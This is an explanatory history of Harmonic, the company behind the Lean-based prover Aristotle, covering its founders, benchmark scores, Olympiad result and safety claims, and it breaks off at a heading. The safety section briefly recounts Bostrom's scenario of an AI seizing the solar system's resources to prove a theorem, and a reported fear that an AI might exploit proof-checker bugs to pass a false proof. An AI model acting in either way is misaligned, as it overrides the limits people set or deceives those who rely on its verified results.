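# The founding and early history of Harmonic, 2023 to 2025

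## The two founders and how they came to start the company

Harmonic, a company in Palo Alto, California, builds AI that writes mathematical proofs a computer can check. Tudor Achim, a machine-learning engineer, and Vlad Tenev, chief executive of the stock-trading company Robinhood, founded it in 2023. Their stated goal is "mathematical superintelligence", an AI that does mathematics better than any human. They named their system Aristotle.

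### Language models, formal proof and Lean

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It writes by making that prediction over and over. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the result is true, and when a model presents a falsehood as fact, people in the field call it a hallucination. In its first public announcement, in June 2024, Harmonic complained that models at the time often gave wrong answers as confidently as right ones.

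This is a serious defect in mathematics, because one false line can invalidate everything after it. A formal proof is written in a computer language so strict that a program can check every step. Harmonic uses Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013. He meant it for proving that software does what it should, and mathematicians took it up later.

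In a September 2024 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About...*, Achim explained how Lean works. A theorem in Lean has the form of a function whose inputs are the assumptions and whose output is the conclusion. For the rule that a + b = b + a, the function takes two numbers, a and b, and must return a proof that the two sums are equal. If Lean accepts the function, the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

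Tenev used a more everyday analogy in The Cognitive Revolution's *Mathematical Superintelligence*, an interview of February 2026. A theorem is like the claim that a chess game can get from one position to another, and its proof is like the list of moves. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks each move against the rules. Beyond the logic built into the language, the rules rest on three axioms, each shorter than a tweet. Tenev cautioned that the kernel could have a bug, or that someone could enter a theorem slightly different from the one they meant. The second problem is more common, since Lean can't check whether a theorem matches what the person meant.

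Mathlib is an open-source library of mathematics that volunteers have written in Lean. With it, people don't have to prove everything from three axioms. Once someone has added a proved theorem, even one as simple as 2 + 2 = 4, everyone else can use it in a single line, much as a programmer calls a ready-made function.

### Tudor Achim

Achim played piano competitively in his youth and attended Carnegie Mellon's music preparatory school. He later earned a bachelor's degree in computer science from Carnegie Mellon, according to *The future of formal mathematics is here* (2025), the notice of a talk he gave at SLMath, a mathematics institute in Berkeley. He then worked on machine learning at the question-and-answer site Quora, began a doctorate that he soon abandoned, and went on to Helm.ai, a company that makes software for self-driving cars, according to the show notes to The Generalist's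 *How a 20-Person Startup Won Gold at the Math Olympiad*, a 2026 interview with him.

Achim's education and his role at Helm.ai are often misreported. He has no doctorate, although HyperAI, a news aggregator, says he completed his doctoral studies at Stanford. On his own web page, he calls himself a former "PhD Student" there and does not claim a degree. At Helm.ai, he was co-founder and chief technology officer, while the other co-founder, Vladislav Voroninski, was chief executive.

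The same page lists five papers from 2014 to 2022, none of them about proving theorems.

*Beyond Parity Constraints* (2016), which Achim wrote with Ashish Sabharwal and Stefano Ermon, addresses a counting problem. A model with n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ possible states, and many questions about probability require adding up the weights of all those states or counting the ones that meet some condition. With a hundred variables, no computer can go through the states one at a time, but random hash functions make it possible to estimate the total. A hash function sorts the states into bins, and the researcher keeps only one bin. Each further random yes-or-no condition removes about half of the remaining states. If it takes about ten conditions to leave almost none, the original set had roughly 2¹⁰ members, or about a thousand.

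Earlier methods used parity conditions for this, each requiring a random group of variables to contain an even (or an odd) number of yeses. These conditions give statistically reliable estimates, but each one typically involves about half of all the variables, which makes it hard for the program to find survivors. Achim and his co-authors used Fourier analysis, which breaks any function of yes-or-no variables into parity pieces, to relate the statistical behaviour of a family of hash functions to its Fourier spectrum. They also introduced two new families as alternatives to the usual one.

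The 2022 paper, with Namrata Anand, uses diffusion, a method better known from image generators, to design proteins. During training, the researchers gradually add random noise to the structures of real proteins, and the model learns to undo each step. To make a new protein, the model starts from pure noise and runs the learned steps in order. Anand and Achim's model produced both the three-dimensional shape and the amino acid sequence from a compact description of the overall fold. The "equivariant" in the paper's title means that rotating the input rotates the output with it, so the model doesn't have to relearn the same molecule in every orientation.

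Neither paper bears directly on theorem proving. The protein model generates plausible samples, but a proof must be correct. The hashing paper is closer because it deals with logical conditions over a space too large to search, but its method produces an estimate. A 2018 paper Achim wrote with Aditya Grover and Ermon is closer than either. It addresses random k-SAT, the task of finding true-or-false values for many variables that satisfy every condition in a long list of short ones. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check, as are proofs in Lean. Achim therefore came to the company with some experience in both logical search and generative models, though he had published nothing that combined them in a theorem prover.

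### Vlad Tenev

Of the two founders, Tenev had the background in mathematics. He was born in Bulgaria and grew up in the United States from the age of five. He read Stephen Hawking as a boy, then Brian Greene's popular book on string theory, and went to Stanford to study physics. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he ended up a pure mathematician because the physicists kept sending him to the mathematics department. To understand general relativity, for example, he would need differential geometry.

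Tenev wrote his honours thesis under Larry Guth, who is now at MIT. Guth suggested that he look at the University of California, Los Angeles, for graduate school, and there Terence Tao taught him first-year graduate analysis. Tao's work ranges from number theory to applied mathematics, and many regard him as the greatest living mathematician. Tenev also did some reading with Tao, who lent him a book and signed it, apparently to make sure he got it back, but Tenev kept it.

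He left after one year with a master's degree. In the 2026 interview he spoke loosely of having done a PhD, but in 2024 he had told Sequoia Capital, "I am a dropout". In 2013 he and Baiju Bhatt, a friend from Stanford, founded Robinhood, whose app lets people trade shares without commission.

Tenev's mathematical training involved almost no computing. By his own account he took perhaps one programming course at Stanford, and as a graduate student he worked at a blackboard and used a computer mainly to type up homework. He began to try out Lean only when he and Achim were already planning a business. Neither founder was a specialist in formal proof in 2023.

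### The shared idea

The two founders came together because they wanted to use AI on one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute named these seven famous problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, in 2000 and offered a prize of one million dollars for each.

Harmonic's founders, a self-driving-car entrepreneur and a fintech founder, had each become fascinated by the idea behind the company before they joined forces in 2023, according to Jan Hammer's *Solving the AI Reasoning Gap*. Hammer wrote it in September 2024 on behalf of Index Ventures, which had just invested in Harmonic. Harmonic's own *Building the world's most advanced reasoning engine* says the company began when both men wondered "on the same day" whether AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and also show that its answers were correct. In an interview with The Generalist, Achim describes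 how he and Tenev discovered that they had the same "impossible dream".

The two written versions are compatible, since two people can have the same idea separately for years and then mention it to each other on the same day. But neither Hammer nor the company gives the date or place, or says who spoke first. All these accounts come from a founder, the company or an investor who heard the story from them. The coincidence of the single day therefore rests on the founders' word, and details like this tend to get neater with retelling.

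The founding year is better established. Jon Victor's August 2024 article, *Sequoia Capital Has Discussed Funding AI Reasoning Startup Cofounded by Robinhood CEO*, reported that the pair had started the company in 2023. Axios' *Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic* (2026) gives 2024 as the launch year, which fits the company's public debut that June rather than its founding.

Early on, the founders chose to work on formal mathematics, in which Lean checks the proofs, rather than informal mathematics, in which a model writes proofs in ordinary prose and people check them.

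### Why 2023

In 2015 and 2016, Achim and a close friend had already talked about using reinforcement learning to prove theorems. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts and its trainers adjust it according to a score. The method was then having great success in the board game Go. Achim told Sequoia Capital that the obstacle to using it for proofs was that no AI system of the time was good at choosing from an unlimited set of options. A Go player puts a stone on one of at most 361 points, so a program can consider every legal move. The next line of a proof can be practically anything, such as a new definition or an intermediate claim that nobody has thought of yet.

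Language models changed that, because the next line of a proof is text, and a model that writes text one token at a time can in principle propose any line. Its proposals may be bad, but if Lean rejects the bad ones, a search can use the rest.

Tenev gave more weight to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. He divides mathematicians roughly into those who produce something completely original every five or ten years and those who read a great deal and apply known tricks in new areas. He told The Cognitive Revolution that GPT-4 was already good at the reading part, finding the one relevant result in a mass of literature. Finding a useful theorem falls far short of proving a new one, though, and Tenev credited GPT-4 with only the beginnings of reasoning.

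The other half of the argument concerned Lean. Achim said that twenty years earlier, formal methods had hardly been used outside logic and a few parts of graph theory, with the four-colour theorem as the main example. By 2023 mathematicians had built mathlib, a large library of proved results that a system could start from. Lean 4, the current version, was officially released in September 2023. Tenev described its predecessor, Lean 3, as more or less beta software, unfit for critical work. Volunteers had nonetheless begun mathlib in Lean 3, and Harmonic could build on their years of unpaid work.

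Mathlib also had gaps. In 2024 Tenev said that it contained very little geometry and leaned towards the abstract, whereas competition problems call for standard tools that every contestant learns. Achim complained that its proofs of advanced theorems were general and compact, which made them poor training material for a system that has to solve problems. Harmonic could build on Lean and mathlib, but they did not include the data it needed.

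Tenev recalled in 2026 that GPT-4 "had just come out" when the founders started the company, but also that the company launched in about the same month as the move to Lean 4, half a year after GPT-4's release. In September 2024 Harmonic wrote that it had set out "about a year ago", which favours the later date. The two men were probably talking and planning in the months after GPT-4 appeared and had a working company by around the time Lean 4 was released.

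Tenev also claimed that he and Achim were "just the first to see" that the two technologies could go together. This is wrong as a claim about research. In 2020 Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI had already used a language model to propose steps in formal proofs, with a checker to accept or reject them, and when Harmonic published its first result, it compared Aristotle with two earlier provers on a benchmark made by others. The obstacle Achim remembered from 2015 had therefore begun to ease three years before he and Tenev started. In 2023 a much stronger language model and a more robust Lean became available within a few months of each other, and the two founders were early in building a whole company on the combination.

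## What the founders meant by mathematical superintelligence

Harmonic opened its June 2024 launch announcement by stating that it was building mathematical superintelligence, but did not define the term. It then described the benefits, chiefly faster progress in science and engineering, but gave no standard for outsiders to judge whether it had succeeded.

Later descriptions did set a standard, though not always the same one. In September 2024 Hammer described the aim as "the first AI with mathematical capabilities superior to humans", which could mean superior to most people or to the best mathematician alive. Tenev was more specific that month, telling Sequoia Capital that he meant a system that could solve problems better than any human and would seriously challenge Terence Tao. He thought it was a couple of years away. In August 2026 Achim set a higher standard, which was to be better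 than "the sum total of all humans". He said one possible sign of reaching it would be a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

Tenev also used the phrase to describe a method rather than a level of ability. In February 2026 he told The Cognitive Revolution that it "really means" the combination of formal verification with AI. A competitor's model that writes ordinary prose could meet Achim's definition but not Tenev's, which requires something like Lean.

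### Why start with mathematics

The founders' argument begins with the claim that mathematics is reasoning. Achim told The Cognitive Revolution that mathematics is the way people break their understanding into small logical steps that others can check. Under that definition, doing your taxes is mathematics too. As evidence, he cited ideas that had once seemed useless. Nineteenth-century geometers studied curved spaces with no apparent application, and Einstein later built general relativity on their work. Number theory seemed just as esoteric, and the digital economy now depends on it for security. These examples show that pure mathematics often turns out to be useful, but they are weaker evidence that mathematics and reasoning are the same thing. Achim's definition makes that claim true largely by counting every checkable chain of steps as mathematics.

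The founders also expected skill in mathematics to carry over to other work. Achim told Sequoia Capital that people who become very good at mathematics tend to be good at science and engineering, and that Harmonic was betting on the same effect in an AI. Tenev offered himself as an example. He had studied little besides mathematics, yet he found code and contracts easy to pick up as an entrepreneur. One entrepreneur is thin evidence, and someone who completes a mathematics degree at Stanford may already have been quick at other things. Achim's better argument came from AI itself. He said it was "an open secret in the industry" that training a model on a lot of code improved its scores on reasoning tests, though he gave no figures.

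Tenev and Achim disagreed about how widely mathematical skill would transfer to other subjects. Tenev thought it would eventually extend even to history essays, while Achim thought it would extend only to quantitative and logical subjects. By February 2026 customers were using Aristotle to check cryptographic programs, but that work is close to mathematics. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) considered the possibility that AI models could solve the hardest mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

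Pat Grady of Sequoia Capital pointed out to the founders that many makers of general models expected mathematical skill to emerge as those models grew. Tenev argued for teaching it directly because AI companies had nearly used up the text on the internet, and he thought its quality also limited how clever a model trained on it could become. To surpass human mathematicians, a model would have to make most of its own training material, as Google DeepMind's Go programs had done. AlphaGo started from human games, but its successor AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself.

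The rival view has done well since then. At the 2025 Olympiad, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose matched Aristotle's gold-medal standard. Harmonic has moved some way towards that view. Achim told The Cognitive Revolution that the company sometimes started from a pretrained model, one that has already learned from a large body of existing data, and that it believed in "The Bitter Lesson", an essay arguing that general methods with more computing power beat human expertise built into a system. He remained committed to Lean, however, and considered the debate between formal and informal mathematics settled in favour of formal.

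### The training loop

Achim told Sequoia Capital that Harmonic's system was a collection of agents, AI programs that work on a problem by themselves. An agent writes a proof in Lean and tries something else if Lean rejects it. Once Lean accepts a proof, Harmonic knows it is correct and can train the model on it, and the improved model moves on to harder problems. Nobody has to check the proofs by hand, so the cycle can run as fast as the company's computers allow. Achim said energy was the main limit, because more energy allows more attempts at once.

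He also thought mathematics offered more room to improve than Go. A program that plays Go against itself cannot improve further once it has found the best possible strategy, but there is always harder mathematics to do.

Achim cautioned that Lean can check whether a proof is correct and identify the line where it fails, but can't measure whether the earlier lines made progress toward the answer. On a problem so hard that every attempt fails, the loop produces no proofs to train on.

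Tenev proposed ranking problems by difficulty, measured by the number of lines of Lean in their solutions. In his scheme, the system splits a large problem into pieces with shorter solutions, gets good at those, and then tackles the whole. The measure is rough because nobody knows the length of a solution before finding one, and some short proofs are very hard to find.

During training, a model can often solve easy problems by brute force, trying every case, and Lean will accept the result. Achim told The Cognitive Revolution that a model trained this way struggles later because it hasn't learned anything more complicated. Harmonic therefore tries to reduce the computation that future proofs will need, and its researchers use their intuition about what will help in the long run to decide what to reward.

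### A table of a hundred numbers

Cade Metz's *A bot called Aristotle* (2024), a New York Times article, opens with a brainteaser that Achim gave Aristotle. It asks whether, in a 10-by-10 table of numbers, the largest of the row minimums can ever exceed the smallest of the column maximums. Aristotle answered no. Metz noted that an ordinary chatbot might also have got this right, but Aristotle produced a program that proved the answer.

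The proof takes one line. Pick any row and any column, and look at the number where they cross:

row's smallest ≤ number at the crossing ≤ column's largest

This holds for every row and every column, so it holds for the row with the largest minimum and the column with the smallest maximum. In Lean, with mathlib loaded, one can state and prove it like this:

```lean
theorem table (a : Fin 10 → Fin 10 → ℝ) (r c : Fin 10 → ℝ)
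    (hr : ∀ i j, r i ≤ a i j) (hc : ∀ i j, a i j ≤ c j) :
    ∀ i j, r i ≤ c j :=
  fun i j => le_trans (hr i j) (hc i j)
```

Here `a i j` is the number in row i and column j, `r i` is the smallest number in row i, and `c j` is the largest in column j. `hr` is the assumption that `r i` is no larger than any number in its row, and `hc` is the assumption that `c j` is no smaller than any number in its column. The third line is the conclusion, and the last line is the proof, which combines the two inequalities at `a i j`.

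Suppose someone translates the puzzle's conclusion as `∀ i, r i ≤ c i`. This compares row 1 only with column 1, row 2 only with column 2, and so on. It is true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. But it doesn't answer the puzzle, because the largest row minimum may be in row 3 and the smallest column maximum in column 7.

The translator could make a worse mistake in the assumptions, such as requiring each `r i` to be one of the numbers in its row and also strictly smaller than every number in that row. No table meets both conditions, because no number is smaller than itself. Anything follows logically from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof that the answer to the puzzle is yes.

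Autoformalization is the automatic translation of ordinary language into Lean. In 2024 Tenev told Sequoia Capital that it was not yet reliable for everyday situations. By 2026 he knew of no competitor that did it as well as Aristotle, but an exchange on The Cognitive Revolution shows why it is difficult. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, said he had asked Aristotle to prove that "all is love", and it had declined because the statement was philosophical. Tenev replied that the first version would have built a theory around the phrase and given a correct proof. That proof would apply only to the definitions in the theory, not to love as people ordinarily understand it.

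### The safety claims

Achim told Metz that any answer the system could output was "basically guaranteed to be correct", and the article presented him as part of an effort to build AI that never hallucinates. The guarantee is nearly that strong for a formal theorem, but it does not cover the translation of the user's question into Lean. The model inside Aristotle still makes things up, and Lean rejects its many false starts. In 2026 Achim called hallucinations "a key part of a reasoning system", because they let a model explore ideas that no human has written down.

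In its launch announcement, Harmonic argued that AI needs verifiable reasoning to be "aligned with us", and that models whose reasoning a computer can check would be "fundamentally safe" in ways that current ones are not. This is true in a limited sense, since someone who receives a Lean proof doesn't have to trust the model that wrote it. But a correct proof doesn't show what else the system did to get it or how people will use the result.

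In *Superintelligence* (2014), as Williams recounts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing material to work on it. Lean could check every line of the resulting proof and find nothing wrong, despite what the AI did to produce it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of AI safety, has long warned that a very capable AI would be very dangerous. After an actual proof of the hypothesis appeared in November 2026, he compared it to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of enriched uranium.

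On The Cognitive Revolution that February, Labenz had asked the founders about Yudkowsky's general worry. Tenev said he was "not so worried" for the time being, because Aristotle's outputs were limited to Lean files. It could not, for example, send a request to someone's email account. He expected the first dangers from AI to look like cybersecurity incidents, and said Harmonic would have to take safety much more seriously once it connected the model to the outside world.

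This is a sensible answer, but it depends on the system's narrow connection to the world and hardly at all on formal proof. A model that wrote ordinary prose would be equally confined if it could produce only text. The protection would also weaken as the company pursued its wider plans. In the same interview, Tenev looked forward to Aristotle running a spacecraft, like a benevolent version of HAL 9000, the computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

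### The Millennium Prize forecasts

At the end of the 2024 interview with Sequoia Capital, the hosts asked for quick predictions. Tenev guessed that AI might solve the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026 and the Riemann hypothesis in 2029. He was right about the first and three years too late on the second. Others expected slower progress. According to Williams, Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and a group of expert forecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

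Neither proof came from Harmonic. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that 10,000 agents, using a model OpenAI had not released, found the answer. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quoted OpenAI's account that the agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and that another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 more to formalize and verify it in Lean.

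Credit for the result is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year, using AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Buckmaster says OpenAI began only after information about their work reached it. On November 20, he and Alpöge announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result.

Whether OpenAI's proof meets the terms of the prize depends partly on the rules about outside forces acting on the fluid. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, described the proof as a result "with forcing", meaning that it includes such a force. This does not rule it out, because the official problem allows a smooth outside force in a proof of breakdown and forbids one only in a proof that flows always stay smooth. According to 科学なるほど新聞's *ミレニアム懸賞問題* (2026), a Japanese explainer, the Clay Mathematics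 Institute has said that the problem is apparently settled.

But the institute had not awarded the money, and its rules don't yet permit it to. Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) lists the conditions: a solution must appear in a refereed journal or similar outlet, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must broadly accept it. The institute can also include the author of earlier work in an award if a solution depends crucially on that work, according to an institute statement quoted by the Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026). Buckmaster gave the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa considerable credit for the ideas behind his own result.

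Lean played a much larger part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge found with Anthropic's model Claude and also released on November 20. He published 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. The next day, the Lean and mathlib communities certified the proof in a Lean community blog post, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The community's checks addressed both weaknesses Tenev had mentioned, a bug in the checker and a wrongly stated theorem. To guard against a wrong statement, the community used the version of the hypothesis already in mathlib, which experts had vetted, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that version. The danger of a faulty checker had become more pressing during 2026. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a spike in newly found bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers, and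 a fear that an AI might exploit one instead of finding a real proof. Breitner built a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false result. It accepted Alpöge's proof, as did Lean's kernel and several other checkers.

The episode closely resembles what Achim called Harmonic's founding thought experiment. In 2023 he and Tenev asked what would happen if, ten years later, someone told a model to prove the Riemann hypothesis and it returned 100,000 pages. Achim told The Cognitive Revolution that one might as well throw the pages away, because they would probably contain a mistake and nobody could understand the proof. The founders' answer to both problems was to have the model write formal proofs.

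Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the real proof took three years and ran to more than 250,000 pages. The founders were right about mistakes. Volunteers with proof checkers settled whether the proof was correct in about a day, while mathematicians were still working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI and shared months earlier.

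Achim had also said that formal output makes a proof digestible for humans, but so far this proof is not. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to be satisfied only once they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which will probably take years.

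## Aristotle's first results, from a benchmark to the Olympiad

### The MiniF2F test of June 2024

Harmonic's launch announcement included Aristotle's scores on MiniF2F, a benchmark of 488 problems from school competitions and from high school and undergraduate classes. Each problem is already stated in Lean, so the benchmark tests how well a system finds proofs but not whether it can translate problems into Lean.

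Aristotle solved 63% of the problems when it had to write the whole proof in Lean, and 83% when it could pass simple subproblems, such as factoring a polynomial, to outside computer algebra software. Harmonic wrote that this software worked "in a trusted way", which apparently means that Lean accepted its answers without checking them. Only the lower score therefore matches the company's promise of fully checked proofs.

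The benchmark's makers had divided the problems evenly, with 244 for validation (tuning a system during development) and 244 for the final test. Harmonic rewrote the Lean statements and dealt the problems out again at random, with 392 for training, 48 for validation and 48 for testing. On a set of 48, a score of 63% means about 30 solved problems. The standard error measures how much a score would vary from one random set of problems to another:

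√(0.63 × 0.37 / 48) ≈ 0.07

The standard error is 7 percentage points, so Aristotle's underlying success rate could have been from about 49% to 77%, allowing two standard errors either way. With 244 problems, the standard error would have been about 3 points.

Harmonic compared these results with those of earlier systems, whose developers had used the original split. Jason Rute, who works on AI for theorem proving, objected in a discussion among Lean users (Zulip Chat Archive, *Aristotle*, 2024) that the two sets of problems were different and that Harmonic's was small. The company also had not said how many attempts Aristotle made at each problem, although provers solve more problems when they get more attempts.

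Aidan Swope of Harmonic replied that the new sets were random samples of the old ones, so they were noisier but no easier on average. His reply addresses the split well, but not the rewriting. Harmonic had repaired some statements that were impossible to prove, which would raise a score, and others that were too easy, which would lower it. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) later found mismatches between the ordinary and formal statements in more than half of the benchmark, but only 16 unprovable problems. Provers did worse on the oversimplified problems after they were corrected. If Harmonic's repairs were similar, they probably made its test slightly harder.

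The training set is a bigger problem for the comparison. Aristotle was trained on 392 problems of the same kind as those in the test, and Harmonic's staff had written proofs for some of them by hand. Harmonic said that earlier researchers had also trained on the validation problems. Rute answered that those researchers had used the problems for tuning and reinforcement learning, without human proofs to copy. Swope said handwritten proofs were by then "a vanishing fraction" of the training data, but he didn't doubt that other models would improve with the same data.

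The results were therefore not directly comparable. Aristotle was evidently a strong prover, but the published numbers can't show how far ahead it was. After the exchange, Rute said his feelings had gone "from suspicion to mere annoyance".

### The 90% score and where the benchmark stands now

In July 2024 Harmonic announced that Aristotle had scored 90%, or 43 of 48 problems, up from 83%, or 40 problems, in June. Aristotle could use outside algebra software for both scores. Harmonic gave no new score to compare with the earlier 63% for Lean alone.

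The company also released its revised problems and introduced an interface that let users type a problem in ordinary mathematical language. Aristotle would translate the problem into Lean, prove it, and return the answer in both forms. Harmonic's published example came from the 2001 International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly world contest for school students, and asks for a proof that a certain number, ab + cd, is not prime. But the prompt already contained a human solution and the Lean statement of the problem, so Aristotle only had to translate each step of the solution into Lean, which is useful but much easier than solving an Olympiad problem.

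Other developers reached similar scores on the original 244 test problems about a year later. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at 88.9% in April 2025 and a version of Kimina-Prover at 92.2% that July. *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, June 2026) reported the first system to solve all 244. It solved 242 by itself and the last two with the help of prose proofs from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Top scores are now too close to 100% for miniF2F to distinguish the best provers.

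### How Aristotle searches for a proof

Harmonic published its first technical paper on the system, *Aristotle*, in October 2025. The paper describes the version that attempted that year's Olympiad. That version combined a proof search in Lean, a geometry solver, and a module that proposes lemmas, which are smaller statements that help to prove the main one.

The search starts with a piece of Lean code in which the word `sorry` marks each missing proof. Lean tracks the goal, which is what remains to be proved, and the facts available for proving it. A language model proposes a step, which is a short piece of Lean code, and Lean runs it and returns any remaining goals. The same model estimates how promising each goal is.

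One step can create several goals. For example, proving a statement about all whole numbers by induction requires proving it for 0 and proving that each case implies the next. One successful step is enough to prove a goal, but the search must prove every new goal that step creates. Aristotle therefore chooses the most promising step and then works on the resulting goal that looks hardest, because if the search fails there, any work on the easier goals is wasted.

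To choose a step, Aristotle uses a variant of a formula from AlphaZero, the Go program. In the usual form of the formula, the search tries the step *a* with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the step's estimated value so far, and P(a) is how likely the model is to propose it. N is the number of visits to the current goal, n(a) is how many of those visits tried this step, and c is a constant. The part after the plus sign is a bonus for rarely tried steps, and a step's bonus shrinks each time the search tries it. Aristotle estimates P(a) by sampling many proposals and counting how often each step appears. It also merges goals that are essentially the same, so that it doesn't prove them twice.

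For each goal, the search can also try to prove the opposite. This helped when Harmonic tried Aristotle on Terence Tao's Lean version of his analysis textbook, where it found four false exercises. One of them said that a function f has slope L at x₀ exactly when, for every positive ε, all points x close enough to x₀ satisfy

|f(x) − f(x₀) − L(x − x₀)| < ε|x − x₀|

At x = x₀ both sides are zero, so the strict inequality fails. The sign should have been ≤. Aristotle disproved the exercise with a function that is zero everywhere.

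### Lemmas and geometry

The lemma module plans proofs for hard problems. It first writes a proof in ordinary prose, then reorganizes it as a series of lemmas with very short proofs. It translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean and corrects any that Lean can't parse. The search then tries to prove the lemmas and uses the proved ones to attempt the main theorem. If the theorem is still unproved, the module keeps the proved lemmas, revises the rest, and starts another round.

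Aristotle's prose proof does not have to be correct. In one draft for Problem 4 of the 2025 Olympiad, Aristotle confused a sequence that decreases at some point with one that decreases at every step. It corrected the mistake while writing the argument in Lean, where the two properties must be stated differently.

For plane geometry, Harmonic built a separate program called Yuclid, following the approach of Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry. Yuclid has a fixed set of geometric rules and first measures a numerical diagram to find which of them could apply. It then repeatedly applies rules to the known facts and solves the resulting equations until it reaches the conclusion. It can also turn some geometry into algebra. For example, lines AB and CD are perpendicular exactly when AC² + BD² = AD² + BC². Yuclid works outside Lean, but Harmonic lists Lean proofs for all five of its Olympiad solutions,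 including the one to the geometry problem.

### The 2025 Olympiad

Aristotle solved five of the six problems, which was enough for a human contestant to win a gold medal. It failed on Problem 6, as did the other AI systems that scored at gold-medal level.

Harmonic's staff translated the six problems into Lean by hand. Where a problem asked contestants to find an unknown number, a language model with programming tools first proposed candidate answers, and Aristotle then had to prove one of them correct. The search ran on a model with more than 200 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), and many copies of the lemma module worked in parallel. During the attempt, Harmonic also retrained the model on its own failed and partial proofs of the problem it was working on. The paper doesn't report the running time or the total computing used. Harmonic announced the result on July 28, twelve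 days after the second exam.

Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had solved the same five problems under conditions closer to the students'. Google DeepMind (2025) had Olympiad coordinators grade its entry, which scored 35 of 42 points. In *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei described two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet.

| | Harmonic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
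|---|---|---|---|
| Problem statements | Translated into Lean by hand | Ordinary language | Ordinary language |
| Proofs | Formal | Prose | Prose |
| Time | Not stated | Within the contest limit | Within the contest limit |
| Who or what checked the proofs | Software | Olympiad coordinators | Human judges |
| Problems solved | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

Harmonic's proofs are the easiest to trust, because a reader has to check only that a few lines of Lean match each original problem. But the result is weaker than the other two as a contest performance, because Aristotle had human translators and extra days, neither of which a student gets. DeepMind's 2024 entry had also relied on people to translate the problems and had taken up to three days. Willison thought DeepMind's 2025 result was much more impressive because it needed neither translators nor extra time. ByteDance's Seed-Prover also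 reached gold with formal proofs, by writing a whole proof and then revising it.

When Sequoia Capital's hosts asked in 2024 what year Harmonic would win the Olympiad, Achim said "Soon" and Tenev said "Maybe 2024", which was a year early. Pat Grady, one of the hosts, suggested 2025. The July contest can't have been far off when they spoke, because Tenev mentioned Claude 3.5, which Anthropic released that June. The best AI result of 2024 was DeepMind's 28 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold (Google DeepMind, 2024).

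### The app, the programming interface and VERINA

On the day of the Olympiad announcement, Harmonic began releasing a test version of an iPhone app to people on a waiting list. Harmonic's *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* describes how users could photograph a problem and get an answer in English with the Lean code behind it. Achim guaranteed there would be no hallucinations in quantitative subjects, according to *Harmonic, the Robinhood CEO’s AI math startup, launches an AI chatbot app*. Like his earlier promises, this one depended on a correct translation into Lean.

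In autumn 2025 Harmonic opened a public programming interface (API) that lets other people's software send work to Aristotle. The project behind *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), which dealt with equations for electrically charged gases, sent it 220 statements. Aristotle proved 111 and disproved 28, with a median wait of 19 minutes. The disproofs were arguably more useful than the proofs because they exposed missing assumptions early. Whole research papers were harder, and in a comparison in *LeanMarathon* (2026), Aristotle worked on one paper for 40 hours and left its two deepest steps unproved.

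In December 2025 Harmonic reported a score of 96.8% on VERINA, a benchmark that researchers at UC Berkeley and Meta had built to test whether AI can write programs and prove them correct. Aristotle did only the proving. Each of the 189 items gave it a finished program and a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program should do. According to Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code*, it proved that 160 programs met their specifications and that 23 did not. The headline figure counts both:

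(160 + 23) / 189 = 96.8%

Aristotle proved 84.7% of the programs correct. The 96.8% figure also includes disproofs, which is reasonable because no prover can prove a false statement.

One of the 23 was a program that finds the most frequent numbers in a list. In the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4, both 4 and 1 appear twice. The specification breaks such ties in favour of the number that comes first, and Aristotle used this list to prove that the program doesn't always comply. The proof calls `native_decide`, a Lean command that runs compiled code, so a reader has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its small kernel. This hardly matters for a list of five numbers, but the guarantee is weaker than the one Harmonic usually advertises.

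### Erdős problem 124

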